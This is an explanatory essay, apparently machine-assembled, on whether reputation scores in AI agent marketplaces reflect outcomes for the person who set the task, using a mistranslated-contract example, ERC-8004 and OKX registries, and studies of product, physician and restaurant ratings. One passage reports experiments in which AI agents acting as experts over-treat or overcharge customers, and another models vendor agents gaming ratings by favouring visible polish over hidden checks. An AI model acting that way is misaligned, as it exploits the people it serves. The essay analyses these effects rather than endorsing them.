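# Whether reputation scores on AI agent marketplaces track outcomes for the person who set the task

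## How AI agents hire and rate other agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It searches, writes, runs software, sends messages and, if its owner allows it, spends money. An agent marketplace is an online service where agents sell this work to people or other agents. As on eBay or Airbnb, buyers and sellers are strangers with little reason to trust each other, so buyers rate sellers, and later buyers check the ratings before they choose.

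*Anduin* (2026), a proposal for a reputation system in AI agent markets, starts from the observation that agents already select and pay for online services to finish tasks that people have delegated to them. Agents that buy services can also rate them, so the score that guides the next buyer may come from someone else's agent rather than from the person it worked for.

### A translated contract

Suppose a shop owner asks her AI assistant to have a supplier contract translated. The assistant hires a translation agent from a marketplace, and that agent hires another that specialises in legal terminology. The file arrives in the right format, and within a minute the assistant gives the translation agent five stars. Eight months later, a liability clause mistranslated because of the terminology agent's error costs the shop owner 9,000 euros.

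The shop owner is the *originating principal*, or "the principal" for short, which means the person or organisation whose goal starts the work. Her assistant is the *delegating agent*, which acts for her and hires others to do part of the job. The translation agent is a *vendor agent*, which sells a service on a marketplace. The terminology agent is an *upstream vendor*, a vendor hired by another vendor, and the shop owner and her assistant may never learn that it exists. The sequence from the shop owner to the terminology agent is a *delegation chain*. The *rater* is the human or agent that submits the rating, in this case the assistant.

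Nobody in this example cheats. The assistant asked for a translated file, received one, and reported that it had. The second hire is also plausible, since *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists subcontracting, bidding for tasks, and buying data among the things agents may do in a service market.

### What a reputation score is for

A *reputation score* is a number that a marketplace or a buyer computes from many ratings of one vendor. It helps buyers choose when vendors know more about their own quality than buyers do, which economists call hidden information. It also gives vendors a reason to behave when buyers cannot watch them work, which is called hidden action. A good score would help whether the terminology agent was poor at contract law from the start or was capable but skipped a check.

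The economist Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, shows both jobs in a small trading game. A buyer values a product at $25 and must pay $15 in advance to an anonymous seller, whose shipping costs are $5. An honest seller ships and keeps $10. An opportunistic seller ships nothing and keeps $15. If *p* is the chance that the seller is honest, the buyer gains $10 with probability *p* and loses $15 otherwise, so buying is worthwhile only when

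$$10p - 15(1-p) \geq 0,$$

which means *p* must be at least 0.6. Below that the buyer stays away, and honest sellers lose the sale along with the crooks.

If the two can trade again a month later, and the buyer can walk away from a seller who cheated, cheating at once brings the opportunist $15 and nothing afterwards. Shipping the first time and cheating the second brings $10 now and $15 next month. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, the second plan is better when δ exceeds one third, so the opportunist behaves well for a month only to protect its reputation. A patient enough buyer will also try a seller with *p* as low as 3/7, about 0.43, even if it expects every opportunist to cheat at the first chance, because a good first trade leads to a second and the buyer can leave after a bad one. The second buyer can be a stranger to the first, as long as the stranger can look up what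 happened, which public ratings make possible.

The game assumes that a buyer who paid and received nothing knows it before the second month begins. That holds for a missing parcel, but a wrong liability clause isn't obvious, so in the shop owner's case the rating fails at both its jobs. The next customer is more likely to choose the translation agent because of its five stars, and neither vendor loses business over the error.

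If reputation scores create an incentive for a vendor agent to perform well, it works through the agent's owner, since the software itself may have nothing to lose. The owner collects the agent's earnings and can repair it, replace its suppliers or withdraw it from sale.

### From ratings to a score

eBay displays two figures for each seller. One is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, which for a seller in Tadelis's illustration came to 21,814. The other is the share of positive ratings among all positive and negative ones over the past twelve months, 99.2% for the same seller. Sites with stars often show a plain mean: add up the ratings and divide by how many there are.

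A plain mean treats a thin record and a thick one alike. A vendor with a single good rating has a perfect score and ranks above a vendor with 96 good ratings and 4 bad ones, which few sensible buyers would accept. The Beta model repairs this. It assumes that each vendor has some unknown chance of earning a good report, and it begins with a *prior*, a starting belief about that chance, in the form of *a* imaginary good reports and *b* imaginary bad ones. Real reports then go on top. After *r* good and *s* bad reports the score is

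$$\text{score} = \frac{a + r}{a + b + r + s}.$$

With few reports the prior dominates, and with many it hardly matters. The choice of prior still has consequences for newcomers, as these two invented vendors show:

| Record | Plain mean | Beta, prior of 1 good and 1 bad | Beta, prior of 19 good and 1 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 0 bad | 100% | 66.7% | 95.2% |
| 96 good, 4 bad | 96% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

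Both priors rank the experienced vendor above the newcomer. The gap is large under the first, which assumes almost no knowledge beforehand, and slight under the second, which suits a market where about 95% of all reports are good.

However, the Beta model estimates the chance that the next report will be good. Even with more data, this isn't the chance that the next customer will be well served, unless reports match results. The basic model also counts reports without considering the size of the loss. If the shop owner's 9,000-euro loss did reach the record of the experienced vendor in the table, it would count as one more bad report and, under the first prior, lower the vendor's score from 95.1% to 94.2%, the same drop as for a late delivery.

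*Anduin* proposes computing a vendor's reputation from the pattern of payments between buyers and vendors, without using ratings. This method has the same gap as ratings, since the assistant paid for the translation long before the clause caused any trouble.

### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping public records about AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and no single party can edit. The first draft, *ERC-8004* by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, dates from August 2025, and the system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the three most active blockchains held more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records by 13 May. On each of the three, no more than 15% of agents had a valid registration file with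 a working address for their service.

The standard has three parts. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. A Reputation Registry holds feedback from clients. A Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as someone else rerunning the job. Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of the Validation Registry on the chains they studied, so under the standard as of May, a buyer had little evidence of quality beyond client feedback.

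Anyone with a wallet, an account that signs entries on the ledger, can give that feedback, except the agent's owner and the operators the owner has approved, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that runs a search site for the registries. An earlier draft on Ethereum's standards site required the vendor to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it. That tied a rating, at least loosely, to a task the vendor had accepted, but it also gave vendors a say in who could rate them. Even by the draft's own account, the rule would stop only part of the spam, and the live version omits it.

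Each record in the registry holds a number, the position of its decimal point, up to two short tags that name what the number measures, and a mark if the rater later withdraws it. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* uses the tag "starred" for a quality rating from 0 to 100, so five stars become 100 and one star becomes 20. Other tags cover the share of requests that succeeded, the response time in milliseconds, or a trading agent's return over a day, a week, a month or a year. A year's return is close to what the owner of the money wants to know. The format can therefore record outcomes, but no rule requires anyone to do so.

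Evidence is also optional. A rater may link to a longer file that identifies the task and includes proof of payment, but *AgentValve* (2026) notes that more than 98% of the records on the three chains declare neither a task nor proof of payment. Even when a rater fills in every listed field, the fields cover only the client and the vendor, with no standard place for the principal behind the client or a supplier behind the vendor. In the shop owner's case, the record would show her assistant's wallet, the translation agent's number, the value 100 and the tag "starred". The terminology agent would not appear unless the translation agent rated it separately.

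Eight months later, the assistant could still revoke its five-star rating and submit a lower one. But only the wallet that signed the original rating can revoke it, and somebody would first have to tell the assistant about the clause. The shop owner could also post her own rating, since the rules allow anyone with a wallet to do so. She would need to know that the registry exists, find the vendor's number and decide that warning strangers was still worth the effort.

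ERC-8004 does not set an official score. SATI describes the registry as a public information layer and leaves each marketplace or search site to filter, weight and display the feedback. Quicknode averages the unrevoked values between 0 and 100 separately for each tag, and gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history. Other sites may calculate scores differently, so the same vendor can have different scores on different sites based on identical records.

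Most ratings of agents do not yet come from other agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of the Ethereum records up to early June 2026, found that ordinary wallets left most of the feedback and that registered agents rarely interacted with each other. The analysis may undercount these interactions, because an agent can sign from an ordinary wallet that nobody can trace to its registered identity. SATI advises rating agents to use their registered wallet for this reason, but does not require it. Either way, the shop owner's chain illustrates what these markets are meant to become more than what most of the existing records contain.

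### agent.reviews and the OKX marketplace

On agent.reviews, agents rate the tools they use on usefulness, ease of use and reliability. These are sensible criteria because an agent can tell from its own session whether the tool helped, the instructions were clear and the calls went through. But a translation service could earn top marks on all three even if it mistranslated a liability clause.

OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened a full marketplace in a test version on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes two linked parts, one where developers list agents and prices and another where agents post jobs and find agents to do them. Payment is either instant, at a price per call for a standard service, or made through escrow, where a contract holds the money until the work is complete. The shop owner's chain fits the escrow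 model. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* includes an example of an agent that hires a specialised sub-agent for a research task and pays it through escrow once the work passes verification.

According to OKX's instructions for agents, the marketplace uses ERC-8004 identities on OKX's own blockchain, and users can look up an agent's reviews. In a companion document (OKX, 2026), a "User Agent" publishes the task and reviews the result, a provider does the work, and "Evaluator Agents" vote on any dispute between them. The agents handle all the exchanges in between without step-by-step involvement from the user. The shop owner's assistant would therefore both place the order and judge the delivery, and the evaluators would have had no reason to look at the translation, because nobody disputed it on the day it arrived.

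OKX gives each agent a single identity that builds up reputation across every kind of work, from tiny automatic payments to complex projects in escrow, and presents this as a particular strength. A good vendor doesn't have to start again with each kind of work, but its record in one kind also counts towards its reputation in another. Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, reported at the launch that early demand was for cheap, repeatable calls such as market data and risk checks, and that escrow and dispute resolution were still to come. If every job counts equally, a vendor could take on its first legal translation with thousands of good ratings, all from price look-ups.

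### The question and the order of the tests

Scores of this kind track the principal's outcome if vendors with higher scores leave the person who set the task better off, judged by that person's own aims once the consequences are known. The shop owner's contract went wrong at several links in the chain, and each link needs a separate check.

Someone first has to decide whether the score should track the quality of the file on delivery or the shop owner's position a year later. Until then, no rating is right or wrong. The rater may also be unable to judge the work. Legal translation has what economists call *credence quality*, quality that the buyer cannot judge even after receiving the service, and an assistant that cannot judge the law may reward the format instead. The rating is also given after one minute, eight months before the loss appears, and judging the file better on delivery day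 would only partly solve that problem.

Other faults show up only across many ratings. One is *reputation inflation*, where scores rise over the years without a matching rise in satisfaction, until nearly every vendor has five stars and the stars no longer help anyone choose. Some raters may also be *Sybil identities*, accounts that one party runs while posing as many independent customers. And when several vendors produce a result together, someone has to divide the responsibility among them. In the shop owner's case, this *credit assignment* determines whether the terminology agent is ever told about its mistake. Once these faults are found, we can look at ways to feed principals' outcomes back into the score, and put one marketplace through all the tests.

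## Decide which outcome the score should follow

To test the score fairly, the shop owner has to write down what she wanted from the job before she sees any ratings. If she sees the five stars first and then decides what counted as success, she can always find a measure that agrees with them, such as whether the file arrived on time and opened.

Research on doctors shows that a rating could follow several different outcomes. *Data Quality Issues With Physician-Rating Websites*, a review of studies of sites where patients rate doctors, notes that physician quality "means different things to different stakeholders". Its examples of measures include deaths adjusted for how ill the patients were, readmissions within 30 days, and the share of patients who receive recommended preventive care. *Vocal Minority and Silent Majority* instead uses the wider population's opinion of physicians. A doctor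 could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The same problem arose in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with AI agents. In it, 69 employees told the company's AI model, Claude, which belongings they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and at what prices. Agents then traded for them without checking back. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each person had an even chance of getting a strong model or a weaker one. For the same item, the strong model sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. But when participants rated the fairness of the deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced midpoint, the strong model's deals averaged 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Someone who chose between price and rated fairness after seeing both results could report that the choice of model mattered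 or that it didn't.

### What to write down

An agent can follow the principal's instruction without achieving the aim behind it. One agent in Project Deal bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. It had judged his taste correctly, but he would probably not have bought a second one himself. The shop owner asked for a translation of a contract because she wanted to know what she was agreeing to. An instruction is easier to check than an aim, and it is a fairer standard for a vendor who saw nothing else. But the principal bears the consequences, so the record should state the aim in a form that someone can check later. For the contract, it might be "what any misunderstanding of the terms costs me, in euros, in the year after signing".

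She also has to choose between the average result and the worst case. Suppose vendor A charges €40 less per contract than vendor B, but one in 500 of A's translations contains an error that costs the client €9,000, and B never makes such errors. The errors cost A's clients an average of €18 per contract, which still leaves them €22 better off than B's, so a company that signs thousands of contracts should hire A. The shop owner signs one or two a year. If a €9,000 loss would close her shop, she may sensibly pay the extra €40, and the outcome to write down is the chance of a ruinous loss. This is harder to test, because there is an 82% chance that A's first 100 contracts contain no such error.

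A reputation system can reduce one harm while increasing another. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents play experts who, like car mechanics, know better than the customer what repair is needed. An expert can do too little (under-treatment), do too much (over-treatment), or charge for more than it did (overcharging). Among agents told to favour efficiency, a reputation system reduced under-treatment (by about 7 percentage points) and overcharging, but increased over-treatment. Whether a principal would call that a success may depend on whether they are more worried about an unrepaired fault or about paying for needless work.

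The last choice is whose outcomes to count, and for which kind of work. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed reputation framework, keeps a separate record for each kind of work, unlike OKX, where price look-ups can count towards a vendor's reputation for translation. Principals can have different needs even within one kind of work. Somebody who wants the gist of a foreign email and somebody about to sign a contract may both buy translation. Pooling their outcomes gives more data, but it answers the shop owner's question only if the vendors who do well for one group also do well for the other.

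### Tracking as a correlation

Once the outcome is on paper, tracking becomes a number. For each vendor, let *Y* be the average outcome it would deliver to the chosen principals on a fixed mix of jobs, with higher values being better, and let *S* be its reputation score. Tracking is the correlation between the two across vendors:

$$\mathrm{corr}(S,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(S,Y)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_Y},$$

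where cov(*S*,*Y*) measures how far the two rise and fall together and σ is a standard deviation, the typical spread around the mean. A correlation of 1 means that the score predicts the outcome perfectly, and 0 means that a straight-line prediction from the score is no better than guessing the average. If every rater became one star more generous and the scale had room for it, the correlation would stay the same, because only differences between vendors count.

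A score can fail to track the outcome because there are too few ratings or because the raters as a group reward something else. To separate these causes, let *R* be the rater's assessment, the average rating a vendor would get from an unlimited number of the market's usual raters. A single rating equals *R* plus noise from sources such as an unusually easy file or a rater who misread the scale. The score is the mean of *n* such ratings.

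Now assume that the noise in each rating is independent of *R*, of *Y* and of the noise in every other rating. It then adds nothing to the covariance with *Y*, so cov(*S*,*Y*) = cov(*R*,*Y*). It does widen the spread of the scores, and this weakens the correlation:

$$\mathrm{corr}(S,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(R,Y)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_Y}=\mathrm{corr}(R,Y)\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}=\mathrm{corr}(R,Y)\,\sqrt{\mathrm{rel}(S)}.$$

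Here rel(*S*) is the *reliability* of the score, σ²<sub>R</sub>/σ²<sub>S</sub>, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in how raters assess vendors. If a single rating has reliability ρ and the noise is equally large in every rating, the mean of *n* ratings has reliability

$$\mathrm{rel}_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose that corr(*R*,*Y*) is 0.3 and a single rating has a reliability of 0.2. These are illustrative values, not measurements from an agent market.

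| Ratings per vendor | Reliability of the score | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Adding ratings cannot raise the correlation above 0.30. Most of the improvement comes from the first 25 ratings, and after that the marketplace needs raters who assess something closer to the outcome.

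The table's figures depend on the assumption that raters' errors are independent. If many delegating agents run on the same language model and all overvalue tidy formatting, that error doesn't average out. It becomes part of *R* and lowers the ceiling. If a hundred ratings all repeat one rater's mistake about one job, they carry about as much information as a single rating, and the table's figures are far too optimistic.

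Researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles compared patients' ratings of 78 physicians on five websites with measures of clinical performance. According to Healthcare Dive, the ratings were consistent across the sites but unrelated to performance. According to *Online physician ratings inaccurately indicate care quality, study shows* in Becker's Hospital Review, between 5% and 32% of the physicians in the bottom quarter for performance in their specialty were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the site. Chance alone would give about 25%.

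A simulated market can't show whether reputation tracks outcomes if it assumes that it does. In the large simulations of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), an agent's result on a task is its hidden skill multiplied by a random factor that typically varies by 5%, and the same result updates its reputation. An agent with a skill of 0.4 therefore usually scores between 0.38 and 0.42. The simulations don't model a separate outcome for the person who set the task, so they can only show how a market behaves when ratings track skill.

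### What a given correlation is worth to a buyer

Suppose a buyer hires the vendor with the highest score out of ten. If scores and outcomes roughly follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, a vendor one standard deviation above the mean in score will on average be corr(*S*,*Y*) standard deviations above the mean in outcome. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

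$$\text{expected gain}\approx 1.54\times\mathrm{corr}(S,Y)$$

in standard deviations of outcome, compared with choosing a vendor at random. A correlation of 0.2 gives a gain of 0.31, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 1.23.

Suppose the average cost of translation errors per contract varies between vendors with a standard deviation of €200. Choosing by score then saves €62 per contract at a correlation of 0.2, about €92 at 0.30 (the ceiling in the table), and €246 at 0.8. If vendors hardly differ in outcome, choosing by score saves little even at a high correlation.

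A higher correlation can help more than a bigger marketplace. Going from ten vendors to a hundred raises the multiplier from 1.54 to 2.51, so with a hundred vendors and a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 0.50. With ten vendors and a correlation of 0.4, it is 0.62.

Pooling outcomes can hide a score's failure on one kind of task. Suppose a marketplace's scores correlate at 0.8 with how well vendors convey the gist of an email and at 0 with how well they translate contracts. If the two skills are unrelated and vary equally, and half the customers want each, the same arithmetic gives a correlation of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, with the pooled outcome. The score looks useful overall and is more useful still to the email customers, but it doesn't help the shop owner, who needs a contract translated.

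### Product ratings and laboratory tests

*Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) tests human ratings in this way. It compares average Amazon user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products, for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms. The product with the higher user rating also did better in the tests only 57% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50% (CU Boulder, *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*, 2016). The ratings also did not predict resale prices, which should be higher for products that last.

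If ratings and test scores follow bell curves, 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, since the chance that two products come in the same order on both measures is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

Choosing the top-rated of ten products would then raise the test score by about a third of a standard deviation, a small gain that costs the buyer nothing.

Small samples explain some of the weakness in the correlation. The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews* notes that the correlation was higher for products with more ratings, as the reliability formula predicts. But The Fiscal Times' *Here's Why You Shouldn't Trust Those Product Reviews on Amazon* reports that the study covered 344,157 ratings, an average of about 270 per product. Many products had far fewer, but noise alone is still unlikely to explain such a weak correlation.

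*Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) replicated the finding. TU Dortmund describes a comparison of Amazon ratings with tests by the German organisation Stiftung Warentest. The test winner also had the best average Amazon rating in 69 of 224 categories, and the link between test results and ratings weakened the longer a product had been on sale.

Much of the argument that followed was about the choice of *Y*. In *Imperfect Progress*, Simonson replied that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality and that the study overstated its conclusions. In *Star wars*, de Langhe and his co-authors took him to be asking whether objective performance even matters, and answered that it does. Each side has a point, depending on the product. For headphones, looks and comfort may be much of what the buyer wants, and a laboratory score leaves some of that out. That defense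 of ratings is weaker for car seats. TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* (2019) recounts that de Langhe paid $300 for a well-reviewed seat instead of $50 for an unknown brand, and later found that the cheaper one had scored significantly better for crash protection and ease of use.

The car seat raises the question of whether *Y* should be quality alone or quality minus price. According to an earlier version of *Navigating by the Stars*, consumers believe that ratings reflect quality minus price. But in the 2016 study, the more expensive of two products that tested equally well tended to get the higher rating. Zeng, a researcher quoted in CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025), describes the opposite effect, in which a high price raises expectations and so lowers the rating. Whichever effect is larger in a given market, a buyer who wants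 quality minus price shouldn't assume that price has already been subtracted from the rating.

### Heart surgeons and deaths after surgery

*Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?* (Lu and Rui, 2018) found that heart surgeons' ratings were related to patient outcomes in Florida. The study compared ratings on the website RateMDs with hospital deaths after coronary bypass surgery, using the state's 2013 hospital records. Surgeons rated below four stars had significantly higher death rates than both surgeons rated four stars or more and surgeons with no rating.

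This result depends on comparing surgeons whose patients were similarly ill. The simple comparison in Lu and Rui's 2014 working paper gave the opposite result, with more deaths among the patients of five-star surgeons. Lu's explanation, in Purdue University's *Study by Krannert prof Susan Lu shows cardiac surgeons' online ratings prove reliable* (2018), is that severely ill patients tend to avoid surgeons with low ratings, so highly rated surgeons operate on people who are more likely to die. The published study therefore focuses on patients who arrived through the emergency department, who presumably had less time to choose a surgeon, and uses a statistical model to account for the remaining tendency of sicker patients to choose highly rated surgeons.

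Critics have doubted that so few ratings could be so informative. The medical blogger Skeptical Scalpel (2014), in *A study says you can trust online physician ratings*, examined an early draft of Lu and Rui's study, based on 2012 outcomes. Only 21% of the surgeons had ratings, with an average of 1.9 each, and half of the five-star surgeons had just one. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, as assumed earlier, the correlation observed with 1.9 ratings would be about 57% of the true one. Sparse data make a real link harder to find, though, so they don't by themselves explain why Lu and Rui found one. The more serious concern is that the result depends on their model of which patients choose which surgeons.

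Lu and Rui point out that patients and their families can observe the results of heart surgery relatively well, which could explain the difference from the product study. A family knows whether the patient survived, whereas most parents never learn how a car seat performs in a crash. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because another study of the same operation found no link.

Okike and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, looked up online ratings for all 614 heart surgeons in five US states that publish each surgeon's death rate within 30 days of bypass surgery. They found ratings for 590, with an average of 4.4 stars and a median of four reviews. The states adjust the death rates for risk by dividing each surgeon's actual deaths by the number expected for patients in that condition, then multiplying by the statewide rate. Higher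 ratings went with slightly lower death rates, but the correlation of −0.06 was indistinguishable from zero. Surgeons in the quarter with the lowest death rates averaged 4.4 stars, as did those in the quarter with the highest.

Noise could hide a modest link in these data. At the same assumed reliability, four ratings would shrink the correlation by about 30%. Death rates are noisy too. A surgeon who does 100 bypass operations a year with a true death rate of 1.7% would, by chance, have no deaths in about 18% of years. Noise in the measured outcome weakens the observed correlation, but it doesn't make the score less useful to a patient.

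Sorting could also hide a link. Risk adjustment covers only the conditions that the hospital recorded, so if highly rated surgeons attract patients who are sicker in unrecorded ways, their adjusted death rates will look too high. Lu and Rui tried to account for this, which is a reason to take their Florida result seriously. Still, the larger study by Okike and colleagues, which used a much simpler method and did not account for this, found no link. A cautious reading is that a low rating may be a warning sign about a heart surgeon, but a patient can learn little from the differences among well-rated surgeons.

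Studies of other doctors don't consistently support the idea that ratings are more accurate when outcomes are visible. Chen and Lee (2023), in *Finding the Right Doctor*, found that physicians' Yelp ratings were positively associated with important measures of their quality. McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018), in *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*, compared patients' ratings of 1,142 doctors whom other physicians had named as the best with ratings of the rest of a group of 41,104. The ratings did not differ overall, but they did in family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics and allergy care. Few patients in these fields see a result as clear as surviving an operation, but they often see the same doctor many times. That may help them judge, although the study did not test this explanation.

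Ratings in agent marketplaces will probably have the same sorting problem. If delegating agents send their hardest contracts to the translation vendors with the best scores, those vendors may have the largest losses from errors even if they are the most skilled. A marketplace that compared raw losses would conclude that its scores were useless or even misleading. It could instead compare vendors on jobs it assigned at random, or at least on contracts of similar difficulty.

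## List what the rater can and cannot see

The shop owner has now written down the outcome she cares about, which is what any misunderstanding of the contract costs her in the year after signing. Her assistant's rating can track that outcome only if the outcome depends on what the assistant noticed on delivery day, or on hidden qualities that happen to correlate with what it noticed. The next step is to list the qualities of the service and note who can see each one, and when.

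Economists label goods by when, if ever, the buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace the labels to Phillip Nelson, who distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. The labels fit single qualities better than whole services, because a translation has qualities of all three types. They also depend on the buyer. A lawyer who reads both languages could spot the faulty liability clause on delivery, so for that lawyer it would be an experience quality.

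The list needs two columns, one for the delegating agent, which submits the rating, and one for the principal, who lives with the result. For the translated contract it might look like this:

| Quality | The assistant | The shop owner |
|---|---|---|
| Price, languages, promised delivery time | Before purchase | Before purchase, if the assistant shows her the offers |
| The file opens and no clause is missing | After delivery | After delivery, if she counts the clauses |
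| The translation reads fluently | After delivery | After delivery |
| The everyday meaning matches the original | After delivery, if it compares the two texts | Credence, as she can't read the original |
| The liability clause has the right legal effect | Credence | Credence, until a dispute |
| The advertised model or specialist did the work | Credence | Credence |
| The vendor did all the work it billed for | Credence | Credence |
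| The contract stayed confidential | Credence | Credence, unless a leak comes to light |

Each column includes something the other lacks. The assistant can read the original contract and the person who set the task can't, but she will eventually learn about the liability clause because she pays for the error.

The last step is to mark the rows in the list that determine the outcome she wrote down. Here that outcome depends almost entirely on the legal effect of the clauses, which the assistant cannot see, so its five-star rating reflects other rows.

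### When visible quality stands in for hidden quality

That doesn't yet make the stars useless. Let *V* be the quality that raters can see and *H* the quality they can't, with the same spread across vendors and a correlation of *c* between them. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum, *wV* + (1 − *w*)*H*, and raters reward *V* alone. Then the correlation between the raters' assessment and the outcome, which is the ceiling that no number of ratings can lift, is

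$$\mathrm{corr}(R,Y)=\frac{w+(1-w)c}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+2w(1-w)c}}.$$

Suppose visible quality makes up a tenth of what matters to the shop owner (*w* = 0.1). If visible and hidden quality are unrelated, the ceiling is 0.11, and the score is nearly useless to her. If they correlate at 0.5, because vendors who format carefully also tend to check the law carefully, the ceiling is 0.58. If they correlate at −0.3, the ceiling is −0.19, and she would do better to avoid the highest-scoring vendors. The score's usefulness therefore depends less on how much raters can see than on whether the vendors who do well on visible quality also do well on hidden quality.

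### Restaurant reviews and health inspections

Restaurants offer a good test because diners see the plate and the dining room, while city inspectors see the kitchen. Farronato and Zervas (2022) compared diners' reviews with inspection results in New York. A later version of their study, *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), covers inspections from July 2010 to September 2016 and includes a separate analysis of the 20 most common violations.

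For each violation, the researchers trained a program to predict whether the inspector would find it. One version used only the letter grade posted at the restaurant's door. The other also used the restaurant's Yelp rating and the text of its reviews from the previous three months. They scored each version by its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to an inspection with the violation than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

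Adding reviews improved predictions most for hot food that the kitchen had let cool, raising the AUC by 0.13. The gain was 0.10 for contaminated food, 0.08 for live roaches, only 0.02 for unsuitable surfaces away from the food, and zero for two of the 20 violations. Negative reviews used "roach" and "filth" more often before an inspector found roaches, and "nauseous" and "poison" more often before a food temperature violation. Even with the reviews, no AUC was above 0.68, so Yelp predicted violations only weakly overall, though somewhat better when the problem reached the table.

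One violation that doesn't fit this pattern is a supervisor without a food protection certificate. Reviews added 0.07 for it, as much as for cold food that was too warm, although presumably few diners ever asked to see the certificate. The review words that preceded this violation were about drivers, phones and refunds. A plausible explanation is that badly run restaurants do several things badly, which is the positive correlation in the formula above. If so, raters can give some warning of a fault they never saw.

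Diners acted on reviews that suggested bad hygiene. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* follows about 2,200 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable and compares bookings in the days before and after a poor review with strong signs of bad hygiene. The chance that the restaurant was fully booked in the early evening fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 19%. Other poor reviews also reduced bookings, so the authors attribute only about half of the fall to hygiene. The effect is small, but the researchers detected no effect on bookings when a restaurant lost its A letter grade.

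The restaurants seem to have responded as well, though the evidence is less solid. Those with a recent review, which makes them easier to find on Yelp, were 1.2 percentage points (about 7%) less likely to commit the five violations that reviews predict best, relative to other violations and other restaurants. A restaurant might attract reviews because it has just cleaned up, so to get this estimate the researchers predicted recent reviews from how often the restaurant's earlier reviewers post about businesses in general. Without that adjustment, and with the strictest controls, the effect shrank to 0.2 points and was indistinguishable from zero.

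This study roughly supports the claim that reputation disciplines only what raters observe. But the 1.2 points measure the gap between visible and hidden violations, and the same gap would appear if exposed restaurants did no extra cleaning where diners look and cleaned less where they don't.

### How ratings can draw effort away from hidden work

In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If working on one task makes it harder to work on another, a stronger reward for the measured task reduces work on the unmeasured one. The usual example is a teacher paid by test results, who drills students for the test and neglects their curiosity. When the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer does better with a weak reward for the measured task or a flat wage.

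Suppose a translation vendor spends 25 minutes of computing time on each contract, *v* minutes on presentation and *h* on checking the law. The result is worth 30√*v* + 40√*h* euros to the client, so each extra minute on either task adds less than the one before. The client's assistant sees only the presentation and gives √*v* stars.

| Minutes on presentation | Minutes on legal checks | Stars | Worth to the client |
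|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 | 3 | €250 |
| 16 | 9 | 4 | €240 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | €150 |

The first row is the best split for the client. Without ratings, the vendor's owner earns the same from any split and may as well choose this one. If every extra star brings in business and the legal checks earn nothing, the owner gains most by moving all 25 minutes to presentation. An owner with some professional pride might stop at 16. In both cases the rating rises and the client is worse off.

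This example depends largely on the fixed limit of 25 minutes. A vendor that could afford more computing time might polish the presentation without cutting back on the legal checks, which is easier for software than for a tired translator. But the price of the job limits how much computing the vendor can buy, and competition tends to push that price down.

The example also shows that the sign of *c* depends on how vendors differ. More stars mean a worse translation if vendors have similar budgets and differ mainly in how they split them. If they differ mainly in skill or resources, the better vendors do well at both tasks, and stars are a fair guide. Sending much more business to vendors with slightly more stars strengthens the tendency for more stars to mean a worse translation. Based on the model's case for weak rewards, a marketplace could require three stars for presentation and not rank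 vendors on it beyond that. The vendor above would then have no reason to spend more than nine minutes on presentation.

### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

The seller in a credence goods market both diagnoses and fixes the problem, so they can get away with undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging, the three kinds of cheating in the car mechanic example.

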